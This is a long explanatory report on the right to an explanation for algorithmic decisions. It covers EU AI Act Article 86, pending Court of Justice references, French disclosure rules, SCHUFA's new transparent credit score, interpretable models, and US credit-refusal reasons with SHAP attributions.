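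Paragraph 2 removes the right where EU law, or national law that complies with it, provides for exceptions. Police forces are likely to want exceptions, because an explanation can warn a suspect. The Court of Justice would probably not accept all of them. In C-333/22, which BEUC cites, the Court held that people must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether going to court is worthwhile.

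### What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR is the most important law that does. Another is the Platform Work Directive. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) point out in *The Right to Explanation* that Article 11 of the directive gives people who work through apps a human review that includes an explanation.

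| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The automated result must be decisive | A person may weigh the output against other things |
| Uses | Any | Those in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Data | Personal data | Any data |
| Who explains | The controller, which can be a credit bureau | The deployer that takes the decision |
| What they explain | How they used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

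AlgoSoc argued in April 2024 that the new right adds rather little. The Commission had left it out of its original proposal, expecting testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions and traceability to help people get redress for the rest. The SCHUFA ruling had also just extended the GDPR to some decisions that a human formally takes. In February 2025, the CK ruling increased the overlap between the GDPR and the new right.

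AlgoSoc also worries that companies will avoid the high-risk label. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. Article 86 does not require anyone to explain an exempt system.

This is less of a danger for credit scores, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. For other systems, the European Union's Digital Omnibus still requires providers to document why they consider a system exempt, and authorities can ask for that document. But providers no longer have to include a short summary of these reasons in their EU database entry. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify, with practical examples, which systems count as high-risk.

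AlgoSoc still found uses for the Article 86 right. A benefits office may use an algorithm to select people for a fraud investigation, while officials take the final decision. The GDPR right will often not cover this, but Article 86 can. It can also cover systems that process no personal data, such as one that schedules shifts using anonymised location data. And people can ask the deployer directly, without suing. AlgoSoc suggests it may sometimes be easier to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions, but few refused applicants will want to go to court for them.

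The later German cases make Article 86 look more useful than it did in 2024. SCHUFA's best defence was that banks consider more than the score. A bank that uses this defence against a GDPR claim is describing the kind of decision that Article 86 requires it to explain, so it would need a different argument to avoid both rights.

Paragraph 3 might still be a problem for the applicant if the GDPR covers only part of what she wants to know. BEUC writes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR right to an explanation does, although elsewhere it calls the two rights complementary. The words "to the extent" in paragraph 3 favour the complementary reading, under which she could get the logic of the score under the GDPR and the system's role in the procedure under Article 86.

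### Whether the right applies yet

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording the right to explanation has existed since August.

Law firms describe the delay differently. Cuatrecasas limits it to the three sections. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says more broadly that the obligations for Annex III systems take effect in December 2027, which would include Article 86. Before the Omnibus, Covington's blog Inside Global Tech gave 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86.

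The case for the later date is that Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in Section 1 and doesn't apply yet. One can reply that Article 86 refers only to the list in Annex III, which is already public. The legislators also justified the delay by pointing to late standards and late national authorities, and a bank can tell a customer why it refused her without either. But the bank may need information from its software provider, whose duty to supply it under Article 13 is also postponed.

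The exemption for older systems leaves this dispute with little practical effect. Article 111(2) exempts them from "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, so the exemption includes Article 86, and it benefits deployers as well as providers. Every system in use today is on the market before the cutoff of 2 December 2027, so even if the right formally exists, no one can currently enforce it for any system.

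The exemption will matter long after 2027. Suppose two banks use identical formulas to refuse two people loans in 2029. One bank's software came onto the market in November 2027 and the other's in January 2028. Only the person refused by the second bank can use Article 86. Someone refused a public benefit because of an old system may have to wait until the 2030 deadline for public authorities.

### Source code for a phone bill

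The Sofia District Court made its first reference, *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), on 25 November 2024. The telecoms company Yettel had sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, the customer argued that Yettel's automatic calculation of fees was subject to Article 86. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the court's 17 questions, including whether a customer has a right to learn which algorithm produces the invoices and what goes into it, and whether a judge must be able to review them.

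The basic problem with the reference is that Annex III doesn't mention phone bills. CK's phone company refused her because of a credit assessment, which the annex does list, but calculating what an existing customer owes is a different use. A program that only multiplies months by a tariff probably isn't an AI system. The Court of Justice could easily dispose of the questions on Article 86 without saying what an explanation must contain.

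If it does go further, the most attention will go to question 4, which is whether a court can demand the "black box data", the source code and the algorithm from the company. If the answer is yes, a judge could check the company's explanation against the actual program, a check CK wanted but couldn't carry out herself. The judge would usually need an expert to read the code, and companies would ask for secrecy. If the answer is no, Article 86 does not give judges this power, but national rules of evidence might.

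Source code also reveals less than the question implies. Dirutigliano and Baldini draw on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, most people can't read code, or the system may be too complex for anyone to understand. Handing over the code removes only the secrecy. In a large learned model, the code mostly contains instructions for combining numbers, and the outcome depends on millions of numbers learned from data.

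Nobody needs the code to understand a phone bill. Suppose a customer pays a promotional fee of 20 euros a month instead of the standard 30, and his contract ends 10 months early. If the company claims the difference for the remaining months, the charge is 10 × (30 − 20) = 100 euros. This calculation explains the charge completely. The customer disputes whether the company may charge it, and seven of the 17 questions are about this. Question 12, for example, is whether a sum calculated this way is disproportionately high.

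Some questions could help customers even if Article 86 proves irrelevant, because they are based on consumer directives that already apply. Question 9 is whether the duty to use plain language extends to automatically generated invoices. If it does, customers would have a claim to an understandable bill whether or not AI produced it.

Question 14 concerns a company that sues a customer over a bill and only then explains how it calculated the amount. If the customer can't be made to share the legal costs, companies will have a financial reason to explain their bills early. If he can, it is risky for him to withhold payment until the company explains the bill.

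### An expert's software

The second reference came from the same court. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, in which an expert used software to write his report for the court. The software was not intended for the EU market, and he adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. EU Law Radar calls the software's task actuarial arithmetic, but the software seems more likely to have simulated a road accident from data the expert entered. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes software of that kind in its summary of a reference with matching questions.

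It is again doubtful whether Annex III covers the system. Point 8 lists AI that judicial authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. According to EU Law Radar, the system falls outside the literal wording because an expert is not a judicial authority, but errors and bias are just as dangerous if they reach the judgment through the expert's report. The words "on their behalf" give the Sofia court some support. But the software must be intended for that purpose, and accident software for engineers probably isn't. Article 86 would be hard to apply in any case, because the judge makes the decision, not the expert who uses the software.

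Question 7 is whether the expert must give "a full account of the algorithm" for all calculations and assumptions, even elementary ones. In EU Law Radar's view, requiring this would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, because no vendor would disclose so much. Otherwise, experts would need to explain only as much as their software licence allows.

A simple accident calculation suggests a way between the two. An expert can estimate a car's speed from its skid marks with

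speed = √(2 × friction × 9.81 × skid length)

With marks of 20 metres and a friction value of 0.7, typical of a dry road, the calculated speed is 16.6 metres per second, or about 60 km/h. If the road was wet and the value was 0.4, the speed is about 45 km/h. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, the driver was speeding only on the dry-road assumption. The insurers therefore need to know that the expert assumed 0.7, and why. The Court could require experts to disclose the method and every assumption that affects the result, but not the elementary arithmetic. Vendors would have to explain some of what their programs do without revealing their code.

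Questions 6 and 8 raise the possibility of a less demanding standard, under which it would be enough for the expert to have adjusted the default settings or verified the result from experience. His check may well make the report more reliable, but it doesn't show the losing insurer how he reached the result. If the Court accepted such a check as an explanation, a bank could answer a refused applicant by telling her that an experienced employee had looked at her score.

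The last two questions are about timing. The Sofia court asks whether it can seek an interpretation of rules that don't apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. If the Court accepts such references, deployers could get guidance before December 2027. Otherwise, they will have to prepare their explanations without a ruling on what Article 86 requires.

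The Court had not decided either case by May, when Smith (2026) concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither could succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet". EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending in August.

### What consumer groups and an insurance supervisor want

BEUC wants guidelines before the judges rule. The guidelines would tell deployers how Article 86 fits together with the GDPR, encourage them to explain decisions without being asked, and link the explanation to the right to complain. They would also set out a two-step process in which a consumer first requests an explanation and then, if it points to a breach, complains to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Article 86 itself sets no deadline, but BEUC wants any deployer that believes it owes no explanation to have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time.

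A deadline would be useful and add fairly little burden. BEUC's much more ambitious aim is for explanations to let consumers spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or ineffective human oversight. It is hard to see how one refused applicant could detect such breaches from the main elements of the decision about her, and a bank is unlikely to volunteer that its oversight failed.

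Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, whether or not they have asked for an explanation. But if authorities treated the two-step process as compulsory, a deployer could delay complaints by responding slowly to requests for an explanation.

Guidelines can't add duties that aren't in the article, so the Commission could encourage unrequested explanations but not require them. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if guidelines don't work.

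A narrower definition of AI may give insurers relief from the EU's AI Act. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, asked several European institutions in April 2026 to clarify what counts as an AI system. EIOPA argued that the generalised linear models insurers have used for risk assessment since the 1980s should fall outside the Act because they are not autonomous.

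These models combine weighted inputs much as the loan score does, so they are among the easiest to explain. If EIOPA's position is adopted, people whose life or health insurance depends on such a model will lose the right to an explanation under Article 86 in the cases where insurers could most easily provide one.

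## Models simple enough to read: a French rule and a German credit score

The generalised linear models that insurers hope to keep outside the AI Act are interpretable, meaning that a person can follow their whole calculation, so they need no separate explanation method. Some lawyers and computer scientists go further and argue that a model nobody can explain should not make important decisions. French law comes close to this view for decisions by public bodies. In Germany, SCHUFA introduced a credit score in March 2026 that consumers can add up themselves.

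### What a French authority must disclose

A French law of 2016 requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. People can then ask for details. *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017) added Article R.311-3-1-2 to the Code of relations between the public and the administration. The article lists four items the authority must provide in an intelligible form, unless this would reveal a legally protected secret.

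Suppose a town allocates nursery places by points. A family gets 10 points if both parents work, 5 if a sibling already attends, and 1 for each month on the waiting list. The last place goes to a family with 16 points, and a family with 14 asks why it was refused.

| What the authority must disclose | The town's answer |
|---|---|
| How, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision | Software ranked the families, and a committee confirmed the ranking |
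| The data and their sources | Parents' jobs from the application form, siblings and waiting time from the town's register |
| The parameters and any weights, as applied to this family | 10 for work, 0 for siblings, 4 for waiting |
| The operations | Adding the points and sorting the families by their totals |

If the family's older child already attends the nursery, the parents will notice the 0 immediately. The missing 5 points would have raised their total to 19, which was enough for a place.

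The French list requires more than the Court of Justice did in the case of CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract, because the Court did not require disclosure of the weights. The list also applies when an official made the final decision, as the committee did here. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it does not mention the algorithm, as Etalab (2020), the French government's data office, told public bodies.

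### The limit on self-learning algorithms

In 2018, the French Parliament allowed public bodies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws that violate the constitution. They argued that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would not know which rules it had applied to a person.

The Council upheld this part of the law in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, but only because of the conditions attached to it. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying on the algorithm alone. If disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, the authority may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. Under EU law, by contrast, a company in this position can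 ask an authority or a court to weigh its secret against the person's right.

The best-known condition, in paragraph 71, is that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

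The rule still allows some machine learning. The town could have software learn the nursery points from past decisions, check them, and then use them unchanged for a year, because the algorithm would no longer be revising its own rules. But a neural network with millions of learned weights would probably break the rule even if the town froze it, because nobody in the town hall could explain in detail how it had treated a particular family.

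The condition also applies only when the algorithm decides alone. A town that can't explain its network could avoid the Council's ban by having an official sign off on each result. It would still have to give the family the four items, and it would have trouble providing the third.

### How the French rule has worked

French courts issued at least 163 rulings based on the notice article between June 2022 and August 2024. The first major dispute over these duties was about university admissions. The students' union UNEF wanted to see the algorithms that universities used to sort applications, but a special law gave only applicants a right to information. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the special law but required every university to publish its criteria after each admissions round and to state how far it had used algorithms (*Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020).

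The family benefits agency, CNAF, has been a much harder case. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question to the minister for solidarity and health, member of parliament Forteza asked how the agency was applying the notice duty. CNAF uses algorithms to calculate benefits, but its risk score is more controversial. The agency gives each household a score between 0 and 1 for how likely its file is to contain an error that led to overpayment, and uses it to choose whom to check.

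The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions and published its analysis in November 2023. Low income, unemployment and an address in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raised the score. In October 2024, a coalition of 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the agency from using the score. They argued that it violated data-protection law and discriminated against people in precarious situations.

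The older versions were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability. They are about as readable as the loan score, so complexity did not prevent the agency from explaining them. The agency kept the current version secret because it feared that people would adapt their declarations to it. The Council's ban on unexplainable algorithms does little here, since an inspector decides after the check whether a family must repay anything. The duty to disclose the four items could help more, but only if choosing a household for a check counts as an individual decision. Requiring interpretable models therefore does little for the people concerned unless somebody also has to show them the model.

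### Twelve criteria and 999 points

SCHUFA published its new model. The score started on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. It is the sum of the points given for twelve criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, says the old system used around 100 criteria, while Blasek gives a figure of more than 250.

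*Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the minimum and maximum points for every criterion, and the maxima add up to 999. The lowest possible score is 100, because a settled payment default still earns 100 points while every other criterion can earn zero. If a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the company about the default.

Suppose a woman has lived at the same address and had the same current account, with an overdraft, for ten years. She has no loans, credit cards or defaults. She then moves to another city, closes the account and opens one at a cheaper bank.

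| Criterion | Before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults: none | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract: 10 years, then new | 49 | 0 |
| Time at current address: 10 years, then new | 63 | 0 |
| Account and card inquiries in the past year: none, then one | 117 | 82 |
| Other inquiries in the past year: at most one | 99 | 99 |
| Four criteria on instalment loans and credit lines: none | 172 | 172 |
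| Mortgage: none | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check: done | 38 | 38 |
| Sum without the credit-card criterion | 802 | 655 |

The credit-card criterion is worth up to 81 points, but neither the move nor the new account affects it. She loses 147 points in total. Under SCHUFA's published points, a default that has just been settled lowers a score by 164 points, and one settled a year ago lowers it by 129. Moving house and changing banks therefore lowers her score more than a default settled a year ago would have. She could not have learned this from the old scores.

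She can also calculate that she would have lost 98 points instead of 147 if she had kept the old account open. With a points table she can work out any counterfactual, instead of depending on the ones a lender selects. SCHUFA counts inquiries for twelve months, so she also knows that she will get those 35 points back after a year if she opens nothing else.

A points table also makes a company's claims about its model easier to check. SCHUFA says inquiries have a weight of around 20 percent in the new score, compared with 40 percent in the bank score. The two inquiry criteria are worth up to 117 and 99 points, together about 22 percent of 999, so the claim holds. But inquiries can still matter more than defaults for anyone who has a score, because going from no inquiries to several of each kind lowers the score by 216 points, while the worst settled default lowers it by 164.

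### What the points don't reveal

The table shows that ten years at an address are worth 63 points, but not why the figure is 63 rather than 30. SCHUFA says that, statistically, people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties, but it doesn't say how much more likely. To check the points, an outsider would need data on many people, including who later failed to pay.

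SCHUFA has such records. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa speichert historische Daten von Verbrauchern* (2026) reported in July that SCHUFA keeps historical financial data on millions of consumers. *SCHUFA* (Stegmüller, 2026) adds that the company holds historical payment data for testing the new score and leaves it out of the copies of their data that people receive on request. Consumers can therefore check that SCHUFA added up their points correctly, but they can't check its choice of points.

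SCHUFA's introduction to the score also gives no figure for how well it predicts defaults. According to Universität Hohenheim, SCHUFA's head, Tanja Birkholz, defended the old score as very good at telling reliable payers from unreliable ones and justified keeping the algorithm secret by citing the risk from competitors. SCHUFA's publication of the new score's points suggests that this risk was smaller than she made it sound, or that SCHUFA is less worried about a score that most of its customers don't use yet.

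Consumers have not found the new score as clear as SCHUFA promised. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints from March to May 2026. The federation picked out striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are. Several people had dropped from a very good rating to a mediocre one without changing anything, and SCHUFA answered their questions with general information. The points table can't explain such a drop, because consumers don't have the formula for the old score.

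One man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid assets and no debts complained about a score of 695. The list of criteria partly explains his score, since none of the twelve measures savings or income. Another consumer asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" He wanted a justification, but a points table can only show what caused the score. Still, he could make this complaint because he knew that his address counted.

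The most serious problem is that a company may use a different score. SCHUFA says that about 25 percent of the companies that used the old industry scores have switched, and it expects about 50 percent to have done so by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. A person who is refused a loan today may have an excellent new score that the bank never looked at. Christine Steffen, a consumer advocate quoted by Jäger, criticises the new system as still opaque on this point.

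Some of the other scores will remain. An investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, summarised by Hesse, found further models alongside the new score, including one for mortgages. Companies can also request additional credit data, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), although SCHUFA rejects the criticism that this makes it less transparent than it claims.

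Germany's new scoring rule, section 37a, may close some of this gap. SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*), and for the new score it can do this by pointing to its website. The duty would help consumers much more with the mortgage score, but vzbv is not sure that the new rules reliably cover every score.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

SCHUFA simplified its score by choice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models simple enough to read to be the norm for important decisions. She argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

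Her first argument is that an explanation may not be faithful to the model it explains. Lenders often explain a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation always gave the same answer as the original, the lender could use it instead. If it agrees in only 90 percent of cases, then for 100 of every 1,000 applicants the explanation describes a different decision from the one they received, and applicants can't tell whether they are among the 100.

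This is convincing for imitations of a whole model but less so for counterfactuals, which a bank can calculate by running the complicated model itself on changed data.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues had an algorithm search for a short list of rules that predicts the same thing, using records from Broward County in Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years if

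- the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- the person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They are not obviously fair, since they treat an 18-year-old man differently from an 18-year-old woman with the same record. But a judge can see this difference and object to it, while COMPAS might do something similar without anyone in the courtroom knowing.

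Rudin argues that most datasets allow a great many different models with nearly the same accuracy, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that the search will succeed. The search can also be hard, because finding the best short list of rules takes far more computation than fitting a complicated model.

She proposes banning unreadable models for certain important decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate the interpretable ones are. This seems easy to defend even for people who doubt her claim about accuracy, because it would produce the evidence needed to settle whether she is right.

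### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes, which also hurt people. A less accurate credit score rejects more applicants who would have repaid. If the loss of accuracy is large, many of them would presumably prefer a correct decision to a clear explanation of a wrong one.

Researchers often measure a credit model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen person who later defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

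How much accuracy a lender gives up depends heavily on which interpretable model it uses. The loan score adds the same 10 points for every year at an address. A generalised additive model can use any curve instead, so the second year may count for more than the twentieth:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(years at address) + f₃(missed payments)

A person can read each curve separately and add up the results. SCHUFA's score has this form, but with a table of steps for each criterion instead of a curve. Microsoft's software library InterpretML includes a modern version called the explainable boosting machine. It learns the curves from data and can add a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its developers report an AUC of 0.928 on a standard task, predicting from census data who earns more than 50,000 dollars. XGBoost, a popular method that combines hundreds of decision trees and is practically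 unreadable, reached 0.927. Logistic regression, which is closest to the made-up loan score, reached 0.907. The explainable boosting machine did as well as XGBoost on this task, while logistic regression ranked about 20 more pairs in every 1,000 wrongly.

Developers tend to choose comparisons that favor their own method, so broader tests are more informative. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, tuning all of them in 68,500 runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet.

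The unreadable methods have improved too. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presented TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets. It takes a whole table of past cases as input and predicts new ones within seconds. Without tuning, it scored 0.939 on tables of up to 10,000 rows, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the established methods. With tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822.

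These scores are AUCs rescaled for each dataset so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can make small differences look huge. If the methods' AUCs on some dataset range from 0.78 to 0.80, a method with 0.795 scores 0.75, although it is only 0.005 behind the winner. The result shows that TabPFN wins consistently, but not that a bank using it would catch many more defaults.

TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, also included the explainable boosting machine, and the best tree-based methods ranked above it. So Rudin's strongest claim, that a carefully built readable model loses no accuracy on tabular data, seems a little too optimistic as a general rule. The gap is often small enough that an unreadable model would be hard to justify for decisions about people's loans or benefits. A lender with millions of customers may disagree,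 since even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money.

A weakness of additive models is that each input counts the same regardless of the others. A recent move may be a bad sign in someone who has just taken out three loans and mean nothing in someone with none, but SCHUFA's score deducts the same points from both. Adding a term for this pair of inputs would fix the problem but add one more table to read. With dozens of such terms, the model would no longer be readable in practice.

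None of these benchmarks shows how much accuracy SCHUFA lost by simplifying its own score. To show that, SCHUFA would have to publish the AUC of the old and new scores for the same consumers, which is roughly what Rudin's milder proposal would require.

### Images and text

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful inputs, which images and text lack. Income means something on its own, but a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers that mean nothing without their neighbours. If the camera moves slightly to the left, nearly all of the numbers change while the picture still shows the same thing. A table of points for each pixel would be long, useless and inaccurate.

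Simple models have a similar problem with text. A model that gave each word a number of points and added them up would score "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same, because they contain the same words. Neural networks do much better because they combine words and pixels in millions of ways, but this also makes them unreadable.

Rudin still thinks more is possible. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) describes an image classifier she and her colleagues built, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos. It can show that it chose a species because the bird's head resembles a particular head in a training photo. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. However, a neural network still calculates how similar the two heads are, so a person can follow only the last step of the calculation.

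An authority or a bank can sometimes use an unreadable model only to prepare the inputs and leave the decision to a readable formula. For example, a neural network could read the income from a scanned payslip, and the loan formula could then use that number. If the network misreads 3,000 euros as 2,000, the applicant can spot the mistake by checking her payslip, even if she knows nothing about the network. This works whenever a person can check the intermediate result, but not for a system that reads a whole job application and returns a single grade, because the applicant has nothing to check the grade against.

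## Reasons for credit refusals in the United States and how feature attributions supply them

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give reasons, whether its model is a points table or a neural network. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. If the model is too complex to interpret directly, the lender can produce the reasons with feature attribution, which divides a model's output into contributions from each input.

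### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send her a written statement of reasons or tell her how to get one. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The bank in the loan example could not just write that the applicant scored below 360, because Regulation B expressly rejects explanations that cite only a missed qualifying score or internal policies.

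The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that administers Regulation B and publishes official comments on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. If the age of an applicant's car counted against him, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if he can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

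However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant could therefore receive only "payment history, length of residence, income" as an explanation.

The duty to give reasons also covers decisions by people. If an employee refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the employee read. If the score falls between automatic approval and automatic refusal, and the employee then refuses the loan, the notice must draw on both the score and the employee's review. Unlike under the GDPR, the bank must therefore give reasons whether or not the score was decisive.

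The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for lenders that use outside information. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is among them. It must also identify the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. An applicant whose file wrongly includes a namesake's missed payment then knows which company to write to. The lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires. If late payments caused the refusal, it has to say so, not just mention that it looked at a credit report.

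### Two withdrawn circulars and a new rule

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders not to use models for credit decisions if the models are too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own method was "not a cognizable defense". In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

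Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons for refusal, such as insufficient income or a lack of credit history, and many lenders just tick the boxes. According to The Financial Brand's *Banks*, the CFPB issued a second circular in 2023 telling lenders not to use these forms to misrepresent a decision that a model had based on quite different data. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, said there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence."

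Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in its entry on the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice doesn't dispute the content of any of the documents.

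Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B rather than the circulars. The 2022 circular consists largely of quotations from the Act, the regulation and the official comments, none of which makes an exception for complex models, so a court could easily reach the same result without it. Lenders no longer have an explicit warning about validating their explanations, and the agency is much less interested in checking. Other federal regulators and the states can still act.

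The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged in April, after roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes: the CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that harm a protected group more than others; it weakened the ban on discouraging applicants; and it made it nearly impossible for commercial lenders to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The list does not include the duty to give reasons, and a copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile last checked on 24 August 2026 still contains the sentence about "length of residence".

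The change on disparate impact makes the reasons less useful. An immigrant who learns that length of residence counted against him may well suspect that the lender's rule shuts out recent arrivals in general. Under the CFPB's new reading, such a rule would not violate ECOA unless the lender had treated him differently because of his national origin.

### From a score to a list of reasons

The official comments accept several ways to pick the principal reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor, taken over either all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

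This is easy if every factor has its own points, as in SCHUFA's new score. In a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of income may depend on everything else in the file, so there are no separate points to compare. Shapley values can be compared instead. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint profit fairly among the people who produced it. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used them to build SHAP, a method for explaining models. According to Günther and colleagues, SHAP has become one of the most widely used explanation methods.

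SHAP needs a comparison group. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 40 thousand, has lived at the same address for 6 years and has 0.25 missed payments. The average score, called the baseline, is then 300 + 80 + 60 − 20 = 420. The refused applicant scored 300, so SHAP has to divide a gap of −120 among the three inputs. It replaces the average values with hers, one at a time:

| Replacement | Score | Change |
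|---|---|---|
| Start with the averages | 420 | |
| Income from 40 to 30 | 400 | −20 |
| Years at address from 6 to 2 | 360 | −40 |
| Missed payments from 0.25 to 1 | 300 | −60 |

The missed payment ranks first, then the time at her address, then her income.

With a more complicated model, the changes would depend on the order of the replacements. SHAP therefore considers every possible order and takes the average. The contribution of input i is

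φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and S is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values. v(S) is the average score with those values set, and the last bracket is the change in that score when input i is also set to her value. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i.

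For the missed payment there are four such sets: neither of the other inputs, only income, only years, or both. Their shares are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The change is −60 in all four cases because the loan score adds its parts, so the average is also −60.

When a model does more than add up the separate effects of its inputs, plugging in an average person can give the wrong baseline. The software instead takes many real applicants from the comparison group, replaces some of their values with the refused applicant's, runs the model on each and averages the scores. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 20 inputs have more than a million possible sets to swap. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* describes a shortcut called TreeSHAP that makes the calculation manageable for models made of decision trees.

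For the loan score, SHAP gives the same numbers as the method in the official comments. The applicant gets 60 points for income, 20 fewer than the average applicant's 80, which is the −20 in the table. SHAP therefore extends an accepted way of picking reasons to models that don't assign points, which probably makes SHAP easier for a lender to defend.

### The comparison group decides the reason

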